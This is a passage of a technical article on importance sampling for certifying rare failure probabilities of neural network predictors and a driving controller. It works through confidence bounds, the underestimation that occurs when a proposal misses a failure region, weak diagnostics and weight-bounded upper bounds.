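# Certifiable importance sampling for rare failures of neural network predictors

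## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Importance sampling estimates the probability of an event under one distribution using random draws from another. Analysts use it mainly for rare events, which occur so seldom in ordinary random testing that counting them gives little information about their probability. They have long applied it to overflowing queues, insurance ruin, credit losses and breakdowns of highly reliable computer systems. More recently, it has been applied to machine-learning predictors, chiefly neural networks and tree ensembles (models that combine the outputs of many decision trees), and to the vehicles and other machines that these predictors help control.

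The predictor under test, g, takes an input x, usually a long vector of numbers, and returns a single number g(x). Inputs are drawn at random from a known input distribution p. The failure set F contains every input on which the predictor fails, and the goal is to estimate the failure probability μ = P(X ∈ F), the chance that an input X drawn from p lands in F. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) defines F = {x : g(x) ≥ γ}, so the predictor fails when its output is at or above a threshold γ, and takes p to be a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. Raising γ shrinks F and makes failure rarer.

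One of their examples is a classifier that scores each category and outputs the one with the highest score. When Gaussian noise is added to an image that belongs in category c, μ is the probability that the noise changes the classifier's answer. This fits the form above if g(x) is the highest score among the wrong categories minus the score of category c, and γ is zero.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tests a driving controller instead. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of equations for keeping a safe distance, controls the speed of a car behind a human-driven lead vehicle for 60 seconds. The lead driver's throttle changes by a Gaussian amount every four seconds, so each test input is a vector of 15 numbers, and F contains every such vector that leads to a crash. Here γ sets how hard the controller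 can accelerate and brake, from 2 m/s² at γ = 1 to 4 m/s² at γ = 2, and stronger braking makes crashes rarer. Nobody can write this F as a formula, but a simulator can check whether any given x belongs to it. The basic method requires only that check and a formula for p.

### Counting failures

The obvious approach, naive Monte Carlo, is to draw n independent inputs from p, run the system on each, and report the fraction that fail. Each draw contributes 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is right on average and each draw has variance μ(1−μ). An error of 0.0001 is harmless when μ is 0.1 and ruinous when μ is 10⁻⁸, which is why the literature measures accuracy by the relative error, the standard deviation of an estimator divided by its mean. For a single naive draw its square is

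μ(1−μ)/μ² = (1−μ)/μ,

and averaging n draws divides this by n. Usage varies: Arief and colleagues give the name "relative error" to the squared quantity, while L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, reserve it for the unsquared ratio and call the square the relative variance.

A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/μ draws. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) give the same rule in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, where estimating a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ requires 10ʳ⁺² runs. A better analysis of the same draws does not remove this requirement. When n is far below 1/μ, the most likely sample contains no failures and the estimate is zero. This happened in the driving problem, where naive sampling produced no crash at any braking strength that Arief and colleagues tried.

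A sample without failures still carries some information. If the failure probability is μ, the chance of seeing no failure in n draws is (1−μ)ⁿ, and this drops below δ as soon as μ exceeds

1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

This is the zero-failure bound. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley.

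The zero-failure bound is one case of an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the sample that is at least μ with probability at least 1−δ, whatever μ may be. This probability is taken over all possible samples, so the tester also needs a rule for samples that contain failures. After k failures, the exact binomial method reports the value of μ at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, explain why this method is valid at every n and μ, and why the textbook normal approximation and Wilson's interval, a refinement of it, are not guaranteed to be. With no failures, the normal approximation gives an upper limit of zero. Wilson's interval gives a one-sided 95% limit of about 2.71/n, but if μ is just above that limit, a sample with no failures has a probability of nearly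 7%, more than the 5% allowed. The tester also can't justify the normal approximation by waiting for, say, 30 failures and concluding that n must be large enough. Bai and Lam point out that this inference is circular, because it relies on the same kind of approximation.

The zero-failure bound is valid but can be loose. A University of Arizona lecture chapter, *Importance sampling*, estimates the probability that a random walk drifting to the left leaves an interval on the right. A million naive runs produced no such exit, which gives a 95% bound of 3×10⁻⁶. Ten million runs of importance sampling gave an estimate of 6.5×10⁻¹⁰, more than 4,000 times smaller than the bound.

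Showing that μ is below 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million failure-free draws. For the driving controller, Arief and colleagues report that checking a crash probability of that size would take 3.7 months by naive sampling, compared with about 400 seconds for 1,000 runs of their importance sampler. The 3.7 months may be an underestimate. If most of the 400 seconds went to simulation, 3.7 months is enough time for only about 24 million of the 300 million runs needed.

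### Drawing from a different distribution

Choose a second density q, the proposal, that is positive wherever p is positive inside F. Multiplying and dividing by q under the integral gives

μ = ∫_F p(x) dx = ∫_F [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = E_q[1_F(X) w(X)], with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here 1_F(x) equals 1 inside F and 0 outside it, and E_q denotes an average over draws from q. The factor w is the weight, or likelihood ratio. If q produces a certain failure a thousand times as often as p does, each such draw counts for a thousandth. The importance sampling estimator draws X₁, …, Xₙ from q and computes

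μ̂ = (1/n) Σ 1_F(Xᵢ) w(Xᵢ).

Every term has mean μ by the identity, so their average is an unbiased estimator at any sample size. The condition on q applies only inside F, and q may be zero elsewhere. If q is zero on part of F, the mean of μ̂ is the probability of the rest of F. The estimate is then too low on average, and the draws cannot reveal the error because none of them fall in the missing part.

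How far a single run strays from μ depends on the weights. The variance of one term is

E_q[1_F w²] − μ² = E_p[1_F w] − μ²,

and it vanishes if q is p restricted to F and rescaled, because every draw then has weight exactly μ. Nobody can use that proposal directly, since rescaling it requires the unknown μ, but it is the ideal that practical proposals imitate. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that the method can turn an intractable problem into an easy one and can also give infinite variance. A poor proposal can do something worse in practice, and return an estimate far below μ together with a small apparent error.

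A one-dimensional case shows the gain when q is good. Let the input be standard normal and let failure mean x ≥ 4, so that μ = 3.17×10⁻⁵. With 10,000 naive draws the relative error is 178%, and the chance of seeing no failure at all is 73%. Now draw from N(4,1), the same bell curve centred on the edge of the failure set. The weight is

w(x) = exp(−x²/2 + (x−4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x).

About half the draws fail, and each failure counts for at most e⁻⁸, or 0.00034. Completing the square gives the second moment:

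E_p[1_F w] = ∫₄^∞ e^(8−4x) φ(x) dx = e¹⁶ Φ̄(8) ≈ 5.53×10⁻⁹,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ̄(t) the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Dividing by μ² and subtracting 1 leaves a squared relative error of 4.5 per draw, where naive sampling has about 31,600. At 10,000 draws the relative error is √(4.5/10,000), or 2.1%. Naive sampling would need some 70 million draws to match it.

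For the same problem, the lecture chapter uses a simple proposal that works better than N(4,1). It starts at 4 and decays exponentially to the right, so every draw is a failure. The same calculation for this proposal gives a relative error of 1.2% at 10,000 draws.

### How the cost grows as failures become rarer

Moving the threshold outward, and the centre of the proposal with it, gives the following numbers of draws for a relative error of 10%.

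| Threshold γ | Failure probability μ | Naive draws | Draws from N(γ,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35×10⁻³ | 74,000 | 340 |
| 4 | 3.17×10⁻⁵ | 3.2 million | 450 |
| 5 | 2.87×10⁻⁷ | 350 million | 570 |
| 6 | 9.87×10⁻¹⁰ | 101 billion | 690 |

Rare-event theory describes such patterns by letting γ grow without limit, so that μ tends to zero, and following the output of a single draw, Z = 1_F(X) w(X). An estimator has bounded relative error if the standard deviation of Z divided by μ stays below some fixed constant throughout. A fixed number of draws then gives a fixed relative accuracy however rare the failure. Logarithmic efficiency, also called asymptotic optimality, is a weaker property:

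log E_q[Z²] / log μ → 2.

A second moment is never smaller than the squared mean, so this ratio cannot exceed 2. For naive sampling, Z² equals Z, so the ratio is 1.

In the normal example, the second moment divided by μ² is e^(γ²) Φ̄(2γ)/Φ̄(γ)², which also appears in a theorem of Arief and colleagues. The tail approximation Φ̄(t) ≈ φ(t)/t reduces this to about 1.25γ, so the relative error is unbounded as γ grows. But log(1/μ) grows like γ²/2, so the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows only like the square root of log(1/μ), and the estimator is logarithmically efficient. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give the general pattern, in which the failure probability shrinks exponentially and the variance shrinks like the square of that probability times a polynomial.

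With logarithmic efficiency, the sample size grows subexponentially in log(1/μ), as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*. Arief and colleagues require polynomial growth in log(1/μ) and call a guarantee of it an efficiency certificate. They treat the two notions as equivalent, but the limit above also permits growth such as exp(√log(1/μ)), which is faster than any polynomial in log(1/μ). The difference seldom matters for Gaussian inputs. When F is more complicated than a half-line, proofs of efficiency usually rely on dominating points, which are the most likely failures in each region of F.

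### Two meanings of "certificate"

An efficiency certificate is a theorem about how the required sample size grows with γ across a family of problems. It may not specify the constants or the degree of the polynomial. A regulator who wants to know whether a particular controller crashes less than once in 10⁸ trips instead needs an upper confidence bound computed from the actual draws.

A method can have a valid confidence bound without an efficiency certificate, or the reverse. The zero-failure bound holds for every n and μ, but naive sampling has no efficiency certificate, and the bound stays far above μ until n is of order 1/μ. A logarithmically efficient estimator does not automatically come with a confidence bound. Practitioners usually estimate the variance from the same weighted draws and build a normal interval around μ̂. L'Ecuyer and colleagues observe that neither bounded relative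 error nor logarithmic efficiency ensures that this variance estimate stays accurate as failures become rarer. Its accuracy depends on moments of Z higher than the second, which neither property controls.

A proven limit on the relative error, with its constants, for the problem in hand does connect the two. Suppose the squared relative error of one draw is at most r². Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance of a large deviation in terms of the variance, then gives

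μ ≤ μ̂/(1−ε) with probability at least 1 − r²/(nε²).

With r² = 4.5, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, as in the normal example, μ is at most 1.11 times the estimate with more than 95% confidence. The example is easy because r² has an exact formula there. For a neural network, the tester has to prove an upper bound on r² from what is known about F, because the sample alone does not provide one.

### When the input distribution is wrong

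All of these guarantees are relative to the input distribution p. Arief and colleagues allow the system under test to be a black box, but they assume that p is known. Their bound on the crash probability in the driving test applies only to lead drivers whose throttle changes by independent Gaussian amounts every four seconds.

Suppose inputs in fact follow a density p* that is at most M times p everywhere on F. The true failure probability μ* then satisfies

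μ* = ∫_F p*(x) dx ≤ M ∫_F p(x) dx = Mμ.

If U is an upper confidence bound for μ, then MU is an upper confidence bound for μ* at the same confidence level. Allowing for a wrong input distribution therefore multiplies the bound by M, and drawing more samples from q does not reduce this factor.

M can be very large even when the error looks small. In the earlier example, where failure means x ≥ 4, if the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability rises from 3.17×10⁻⁵ to 1.4×10⁻⁴, a factor of 4.4. But the ratio of the two densities is exp(0.087x²)/1.1, which grows without limit, so no finite M exists. If sensor readings could never exceed 8, M would be about 235, still some fifty times the actual increase in failure probability. A slightly wrong mean also makes the density ratio unbounded in the tail.

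Good agreement between p and recorded data is little help here, because the data lie mostly outside F. If the failure probability μ is 10⁻⁸ under p, moving a thousandth of the total probability into F changes no event's probability by more than 0.001, and a thousand recorded inputs would contain only about one from the moved part. But the failure probability rises about a hundred-thousandfold. A finite M has to come from knowledge of the input distribution's tail inside F, such as physical limits on what a sensor can report or a driver can do.

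## Why an unbiased estimate can fall far below the truth

The importance sampling estimate μ̂ has mean μ whenever the proposal q is positive throughout F. This makes it unlikely that μ̂ is far above μ, but does almost nothing to prevent it from being far below.

### A lower bound from any proposal

Weights are never negative, so μ̂ cannot balance very large values with negative ones. If μ̂ reached μ/δ with probability greater than δ, those outcomes alone would push its mean above μ. This is Markov's inequality:

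P(μ̂ ≥ μ/δ) ≤ δ.

Therefore, δμ̂ is a lower bound on μ with probability at least 1−δ. The tester needs no variance estimate, no minimum sample size and no knowledge of F. The bound still holds if q is zero on part of F, because the mean of μ̂ is then below μ.

At 95% confidence this bound is only a twentieth of the estimate. Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, get a tighter bound by repeating the estimate. They bound the probability that a belief network, a graphical probability model, assigns to a set of observations. When this probability is below 10⁻²⁰, the usual inequalities require impractically many samples. They credit the use of Markov's inequality to Gomes and colleagues, who applied it in 2007 to model counting, which means counting the solutions of a logical formula. If k independent estimates each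 exceed αμ with probability at most 1/α, the probability that all of them do is at most 1/αᵏ. The smallest estimate divided by α is therefore a lower bound with confidence 1 − 1/αᵏ. With ten estimates, α = 1.35 gives 95% confidence.

So a tester can use any proposal distribution to show that a system is too dangerous. If ten independent runs all give estimates above 1.35×10⁻⁶, then μ is above 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. Showing that μ is below 10⁻⁶ requires a bound on the probability that an estimate falls far below μ.

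### Why the sample gives no matching upper bound

Suppose the output Z of a single draw equals some huge number M with probability ε, and otherwise follows an unremarkable distribution with mean μ₁. Its overall mean is

(1−ε)μ₁ + εM.

All n draws miss M with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, which is at least 1−nε. For n = 10,000 and ε = 10⁻¹², only about one experiment in a hundred million contains M. In the others, the sample looks the same as if M did not exist, yet M = 10¹¹ would add 0.1 to the mean. No calculation on the sample alone can account for this, so the only upper bound that always holds is the trivial one, μ ≤ 1. Naive sampling avoids the problem because its outputs are 0 or 1, so an outcome of probability ε can add at most ε to the mean. A proposal with a proven limit on its weights similarly limits how much an unseen outcome can add.

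Statisticians meet the same asymmetry when they estimate marginal likelihoods. A marginal likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to its data, averaged over the model's unknown parameters, and statisticians use it to choose between models. They usually work with its logarithm. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) states that the log of a non-negative unbiased estimate exceeds the log of the true value by more than b with probability below e⁻ᵇ, which is Markov's inequality with δ = e⁻ᵇ.

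Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, also obtained an upper bound by running the estimator in reverse, starting from an exact draw from the target distribution. They had such a draw only when they simulated the data themselves, and they knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data.

The corresponding distribution for a failure probability is p restricted to F, and an exact draw from it is a failure X that arose under the input distribution. The average of q(X)/p(X) over such failures is

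∫_F [q(x)/p(x)] [p(x)/μ] dx = q(F)/μ ≤ 1/μ,

where q(F) is the probability that a draw from q fails. Markov's inequality then gives μ ≤ w(X)/δ with probability at least 1−δ, provided the tester fixed q before seeing X. A single natural failure thus yields a valid upper bound. But finding one takes about 1/μ naive runs, and if q neglects the region where it occurred, w(X) may be so large that the bound exceeds 1.

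### A failure region that the proposal misses

A variant of the earlier normal example adds a second way to fail. The input is standard normal, and the system fails when x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −3.6. The tester has found only the failures at x ≥ 4 and draws from N(4,1), with weight w(x) = exp(8−4x).

| | x ≥ 4 | x ≤ −3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under p | 3.17×10⁻⁵ | 1.59×10⁻⁴ |
| Probability under q | 0.5 | 1.5×10⁻¹⁴ |
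| Weight | at most 3.4×10⁻⁴ | at least 5.3×10⁹ |
| Contribution to the second moment | 5.5×10⁻⁹ | 5.8×10⁶ |

The true failure probability is 1.91×10⁻⁴. With 10,000 draws, the estimate settles near 3.17×10⁻⁵, a sixth of the true value, and its relative standard error, estimated from the same sample, is about 2%. The usual 95% interval runs from about 3.0×10⁻⁵ to 3.3×10⁻⁵, and the true value is more than 230 estimated standard errors above the estimate. A million draws would reduce the estimated relative standard error to 0.2% but leave the estimate near 3.17×10⁻⁵.

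The estimator is still unbiased. In about one experiment in 7 billion, one of the 10,000 draws lands in the missed tail. Its weight averages 1.07×10¹⁰, so after dividing by 10,000 the tester would report an impossible failure probability of about a million. Averaging that estimate with 7 billion others that are six times too small gives exactly the right value.

The last row of the table comes from completing the square, as before:

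∫₋∞^(−3.6) e^(8−4x) φ(x) dx = e¹⁶ Φ̄(−0.4) ≈ 5.8×10⁶.

With this term included, the standard deviation of μ̂ at 10,000 draws is about 24, more than 100,000 times μ. The measured variance doesn't reflect this because it uses the same draws as the estimate and omits the same tail.

This tester would do better with naive sampling. Ten thousand draws from p contain 1.9 failures on average, which gives an estimate with a relative error of 72%. If the draws contained no failures, the zero-failure bound would be 3.0×10⁻⁴, which is above the true failure probability.

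### The general theorem

Arief and colleagues prove that this happens for a whole family of problems. Failure means x ≥ γ or x ≤ −kγ, with 0 < k < 3, and the proposal is N(γ,1). The first part of their theorem concerns the true second moment of Z, which, divided by μ², grows exponentially in γ. The missed tail contributes

e^(γ²) Φ̄((k−1)γ)

to that second moment. When k is below 1, this approaches e^(γ²) while μ² is shrinking towards zero. When k is above 1, it behaves like exp(γ²[1 − (k−1)²/2]) and μ² like exp(−γ²), leaving aside factors that vary only polynomially. The exponent of the ratio is then γ²[2 − (k−1)²/2], which is positive exactly when k < 3. Beyond k = 3 the missed tail is so improbable that even its enormous weights no longer spoil the variance.

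The second part describes what the tester sees when n grows only polynomially in γ. The estimate is within a fraction ε of Φ̄(γ), the probability of the right tail alone, except with probability of order γ/(nε²). With similarly high probability, the measured second moment divided by the squared estimate stays below a limit of order γ. This happens because a draw reaches the missed tail with probability Φ̄((1+k)γ), which shrinks exponentially, so a sample of polynomial size almost certainly contains no such draw. The estimate is then computed as if failure meant only x ≥ γ, and the proposal is excellent for that simpler problem.

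*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier conference version, limits the measured squared relative error per draw only to order n². Dividing by n gives the squared error of the average, whose limit still grows with n, so this bound does not imply that the result would look settled. The warning about hidden underestimation relies instead on the later bound of order γ.

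The theorem concerns a tester who knows only one of two failure regions, and anyone testing a black box can easily be in that position. In the example with k = 0.9, the input density at −3.6 is over four times that at 4, so a search that stops at the first failure it finds may miss the more likely kind. Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting, two general-purpose samplers for black boxes, carry the same risk. A later section gives their measurements.

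### Variance and underestimation are separate problems

For k between 1 and 3, the true variance still explodes, but the missed tail is the smaller one, so the estimate may be nearly right. With γ = 4 and k = 1.2, the missed tail holds 2.4% of the failure probability, so the estimate is about 2.4% too low. Most testers would accept that error.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse how the accuracy of μ̂ depends on the sample size in this case. Accuracy first improves as the random error on the right shrinks. It then stalls, because most of the remaining error comes from the unsampled left tail, and improves again only when the sample is large enough to reach that tail. For γ = 4 and k = 1.2, the error stalls at 2.4% from about 7,500 draws until about 10¹⁸. Naive sampling needs some 50 million draws to reach that error, and is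 more accurate beyond that point. It samples the left tail once in every 1.3 million draws, while N(4,1) almost never does. Choi and Glynn conclude that variance alone does not determine which of two estimators is better, since that depends on the computing budget and the accuracy required.

They also prove a general version, in which the sample size grows exponentially as failures become rarer. To leading order, the estimate then approaches the probability of the part of F that q reaches often enough to appear in a sample of that size. A larger sample enlarges this part, so the estimate rises towards μ from below. It reaches μ at a sample size of roughly e^D, where D is the relative entropy between q and the ideal proposal, which is p restricted to F. D is the average log ratio of the ideal proposal's density to q's, taken under the ideal proposal. The tester cannot calculate D without knowing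 F.

An underestimate can occur even with a single failure region. Suppose failure means x ≥ 4, but the tester centres the proposal at 8. Nearly every draw fails, but most of the failure probability lies just above 4, where only a few draws in 10,000 land. A typical run of 1,000 draws gives roughly a tenth of the true value. In experiments on averages of normal variables, Choi and Glynn found that a proposal shifted too little gave no failures until the sample was large, while one shifted too far gave failures early but underestimated their probability.

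### Counterexamples from large deviations theory

Importance sampling can have high variance even when the proposal is chosen carefully. Large deviations theory describes how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink, and it identifies the most likely way for each event to occur. A long-standing rule is to centre the proposal on that most likely way. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed problems in which this rule performs provably badly. As the event becomes rarer, the variance falls more slowly than that of a naive estimator in some of these problems and rises in others. In still others, it is infinite.

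The two-tail family shows how each can happen. For k above 1, the most likely failure is x = γ, so the rule gives the proposal N(γ,1). The missed tail's contribution to the second moment, exp(γ²[1 − (k−1)²/2]), grows with γ when k is below 1+√2, about 2.41. Between 2.41 and 1+√3, about 2.73, it shrinks, but more slowly than the naive variance, which behaves like exp(−γ²/2). From 2.73 to 3, the proposal beats naive sampling but is not logarithmically efficient. The variance becomes infinite if the left tail of p is replaced by one that decays only like e^(−|x|) and the proposal stays normal, because the weight then grows faster than the tail shrinks.

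In each of Glasserman and Wang's examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way. The leading-order theory leaves out the less likely ways because they hardly affect the probability, but they can still dominate the variance. Glasserman and Wang's alternative estimators give these less likely ways explicit weight. Chan and Lai later studied the same problem in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (2007). In the two-tail problem, the fix is to draw part of the sample around −kγ, which requires knowing that failures occur there.

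### Can diagnostics find the missing region?

Practitioners have other checks on a weighted sample besides its measured relative error. The most common is the effective sample size, which is meant to be the number of draws from the target distribution itself that would be as informative as the n weighted ones. The usual formula is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is n when all n weights are equal and about 1 when a single weight dominates. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2022) traces part of the measure's derivation to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong.

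To judge an estimate of μ, the tester sets the weight of every non-failing draw to zero. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the effective sample size by n² then gives n/(1+r̂²), where r̂ is the measured relative error of one draw. The effective sample size therefore adds no information beyond n and the measured relative error. In the example with failures at x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −3.6, it is about 1,800 out of 10,000, which looks adequate. The same formula with the true second moment and μ in place of their sample versions gives 6×10⁻¹¹.

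The Pareto-k diagnostic checks whether the importance weights have too heavy a tail. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, base it on a result from extreme value theory that the upper tail of most textbook distributions is close to a generalized Pareto distribution. The shape parameter k of that distribution (unrelated to the k of the two-tail problem) determines which moments exist. The variance is finite only when k is below 1/2, and the mean only when k is below 1. They fit this distribution to the largest weights (300 in a sample of 10,000) and call the fitted shape k̂. In their simulations, estimates were useful in practice up to a k̂ of about 0.7. Above that, convergence was impractically slow and the error estimates were unreliable, so their software issues a warning.

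Both checks work when the problem is visible in the sample. For failures at x ≥ 4 and a proposal centred at 8, the few draws nearest to 4 carry nearly all the weight, so the effective sample size is about 2 out of 1,000 and k̂ is far above 0.7. The tester would know to distrust the low estimate.

The missed tail leaves no such sign. Among the failing draws from N(4,1), no weight exceeds e⁻⁸, and many are close to that limit. A tail that ends this abruptly gives a k̂ near −1, as a uniform distribution would.

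Vehtari and colleagues advise against this calculation when the quantity being averaged, h, can be zero, as 1_F can. They instead multiply each weight by √(1+h²). Non-failing draws then count too, and the largest weights belong to harmless inputs between the centre of p and the failures. With this version k̂ is about 1.5, so the tester does get a warning. But the warning arises because q covers p poorly as a whole, which the tester intended when moving the draws towards failures. The tester would get the same warning if failure meant x ≥ 4 alone, and in that problem the estimate is accurate to 2%.

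No diagnostic computed from the sample alone can reliably distinguish the correct estimate from the one that is too low. If the one-tail and two-tail problems use the same 10,000 draws from N(4,1), the two samples have identical inputs, weights and failures unless a draw falls below −3.6, which has a probability of 1.5×10⁻¹⁰. One estimate is right and the other is six times too small, but any statistic computed from the samples has the same value in both problems, so a diagnostic that rejects the wrong estimate also rejects the right one.

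Variance is unreliable as a stopping rule more generally. Chatterjee and Diaconis, quoted in R-bloggers' *importance sampling with infinite variance*, point out that for any given tolerance, such a test will very probably declare convergence by a sample size that does not depend on the two distributions, even though true convergence may take arbitrarily long. They suggest monitoring the largest weight as a share of the total instead. In the two-tail example that share is about 0.1%, so this check also shows no sign of a problem.

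Smoothing the weights does not restore the missing probability either. Vehtari and colleagues replace the largest weights with values from a fitted Pareto distribution but cap these values at the largest weight in the sample. Here the cap is about 3.4×10⁻⁴, and the missing weights are above 5×10⁹.

Relying on agreement between methods isn't safe either. Grosse and colleagues credit Iain Murray with the observation that seemingly very different algorithms can give nearly the same marginal likelihood, with apparent confidence, and all be far from the true value. The same thing happens in the two-tail problem. The exponential proposal from the earlier example, which starts at 4 and decays to the right, also gives 3.17×10⁻⁵, with an even smaller reported error than N(4,1). Both proposals were built by someone who expected failures only on the right.

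## Turning weighted samples into a valid upper bound

A proof about the failure set F can rule out a rare failure with an enormous weight, which samples from q cannot do. If the tester proves that w(x) ≤ B for every x in F, then the output of a single draw, Z = 1_F(X) w(X), lies between 0 and B. Any part of F that q reaches with probability ε then adds at most εB to μ. For neural networks, the tester can prove such a bound using dominating points, as a later section explains.

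B can be far below 1. In the normal example, with failures at x ≥ 4 and draws from N(4,1), B is e⁻⁸, or about 3.35×10⁻⁴. This value depends on knowing that no failure lies below 4. A weight bound that covers every input, failing or not, is never below 1, because p and q both integrate to 1, so p cannot be smaller than q everywhere.

### Three bounds from a weight bound

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, applies to independent outcomes between 0 and 1. Their average falls short of its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Applying this to Z/B, setting the probability equal to δ and multiplying through by B gives

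μ ≤ μ̂ + B √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1−δ.

This bound allows for a variance of B²/4, the largest possible for outcomes between 0 and B, regardless of how the outcomes are spread. In the normal example, B²/4 is about six times the actual variance.

Bennett's inequality uses the true variance V of Z instead, and its margin is √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + B ln(1/δ)/(3n). The tester doesn't know V. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, show that for outcomes between 0 and 1 the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n−1)) with probability at most δ. They spend half of δ on this statement and half on Bennett's inequality. Writing L = ln(2/δ), the correction to the standard deviation adds at most 2L/(n−1) to the margin, and Bennett's last term adds at most L/(3(n−1)). After rescaling by B, the result is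 the empirical Bernstein bound:

μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V̂L/n) + 7BL/(3(n−1)),

where V̂ is the sample variance of Z. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) mentions a later refinement by Gao and Zhou that replaces n−1 with n, a negligible change here. The sample variance was useless for detecting a missed failure region, but it is safe in this formula because the last term pays for whatever the sample has missed. That payment is enough only if B really covers all of F.

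The third bound turns the weighted sample back into a count. The tester keeps each failing draw with probability w/B, using a fresh random number for each, and discards the rest. A draw from q then ends up as a kept failure with probability

E_q[1_F(X) w(X)/B] = μ/B,

so the number kept, K, follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability μ/B. The exact binomial method gives an upper confidence bound on μ/B, and multiplying it by B gives one on μ. If no draw failed, there is nothing to thin, and the zero-failure bound becomes

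μ ≤ B(1 − δ^(1/n)) ≈ B ln(1/δ)/n,

or about 3B/n at 95% confidence.

The table compares the three at 95% confidence and n = 10,000. The middle column is for the normal example (μ = 3.17×10⁻⁵) with a typical sample, in which the estimate and its variance are close to their true values and thinning keeps 944 failures.

| Bound | Normal example | No failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.58×10⁻⁵ | 0.012B |
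| Empirical Bernstein | 3.38×10⁻⁵ | 0.00086B |
| Thinned binomial | 3.33×10⁻⁵ | 0.00030B |

Thinning discards information, which roughly doubles the variance of the estimate in this example. It still gives the tightest bound here because the exact binomial calculation avoids the slack in the general inequalities. Empirical Bernstein gives a tighter bound than thinning when most failures have weights far below B. At 95% confidence and large n, this happens when the variance of Z is below a threshold slightly above Bμ/3.

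Importance sampling can need far fewer draws than naive sampling. Suppose the tester knows that every failure has x ≥ 4, but not which of those inputs fail. If no draw from N(4,1) fails, about 100,000 draws are enough to show that μ is below 10⁻⁸, whereas naive sampling needs 300 million.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is the closest published precedent for thinning. It guarantees a classifier's error rate when the inputs in deployment follow a different distribution from the labelled examples. The method keeps each labelled example with probability w/b, where b is a known upper limit on the weights, and applies the exact binomial method to the errors among the examples kept. Because b must bound the weight of every input, it is at least 1, so the method cannot do better than an equally large sample from the target distribution. The version above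 thins only the failures, so B has to bound the weights only on F and can be much smaller. In both versions the tester must thin only once. The error probability δ includes the randomness of thinning, so repeating the step until the bound looks good would invalidate the bound.

Thinning is unnecessary if all failures have the same weight. In *Bounding rare event probabilities in computer experiments*, Auffray, Barbillon and Marin (2011) draw from p restricted to a set R̂ that should contain F. Every weight then equals P(R̂), the probability of that set under p, and the upper confidence bound is P(R̂) times the ordinary binomial bound. They apply the method to the risk that a load released by an aircraft hits the aircraft, where each simulation takes a lot of computation. They build R̂ from a statistical model fitted to a small number of runs, so it may leave out some failures. To cover these,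 they add a second term to the bound. This term is valid only if the system's output behaves like a draw from the fitted model.

### Why the largest observed weight will not do

Replacing B with the largest weight among the observed failures can make the bound invalid. In the earlier two-tail problem, where the system also fails at x ≤ −3.6, this weight is almost exactly e⁻⁸ and gives the three bounds in the middle column of the table. The true failure probability is 1.91×10⁻⁴, more than five times the largest of these bounds. No finite B exists in this problem because the weight keeps growing to the left, but the sample almost never contains a failure from the left tail, where the weights are large.

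Setting B too low can invalidate the bound. Suppose each draw from q has probability 1/(10n) of landing in some part of F. A sample of n draws will usually miss that part, but if the weight there is 100B, it adds 10B/n to μ, over three times the zero-failure bound.

Analysts of logged data sometimes use the sample to choose a weight limit anyway. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) uses records from a search engine's advertising system to predict the effect of changing it. The method gives zero weight to any record whose weight reaches a cutoff R, and in practice R was the fifth largest weight observed. A footnote calls this a slight abuse, since the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data. The method at least allows separately for the records it discards, which someone who uses the largest observed weight as B does not do.

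### Defensive mixtures

One way to get a valid weight bound without knowing anything about F is to take part of the sample from the input distribution itself. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the proposal

q = αs + (1−α)p,

where s is a surrogate distribution concentrated on suspected failures. Since q is never below (1−α)p, the weight never exceeds 1/(1−α). Such a proposal is a defensive mixture, an idea they trace to a 1995 paper by Hesterberg.

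Their aim is to certify viable initial sets, which are sets of starting states from which a controlled system meets its specification. They bound the probability of a violation by putting B = 1/(1−α) into the empirical Bernstein bound:

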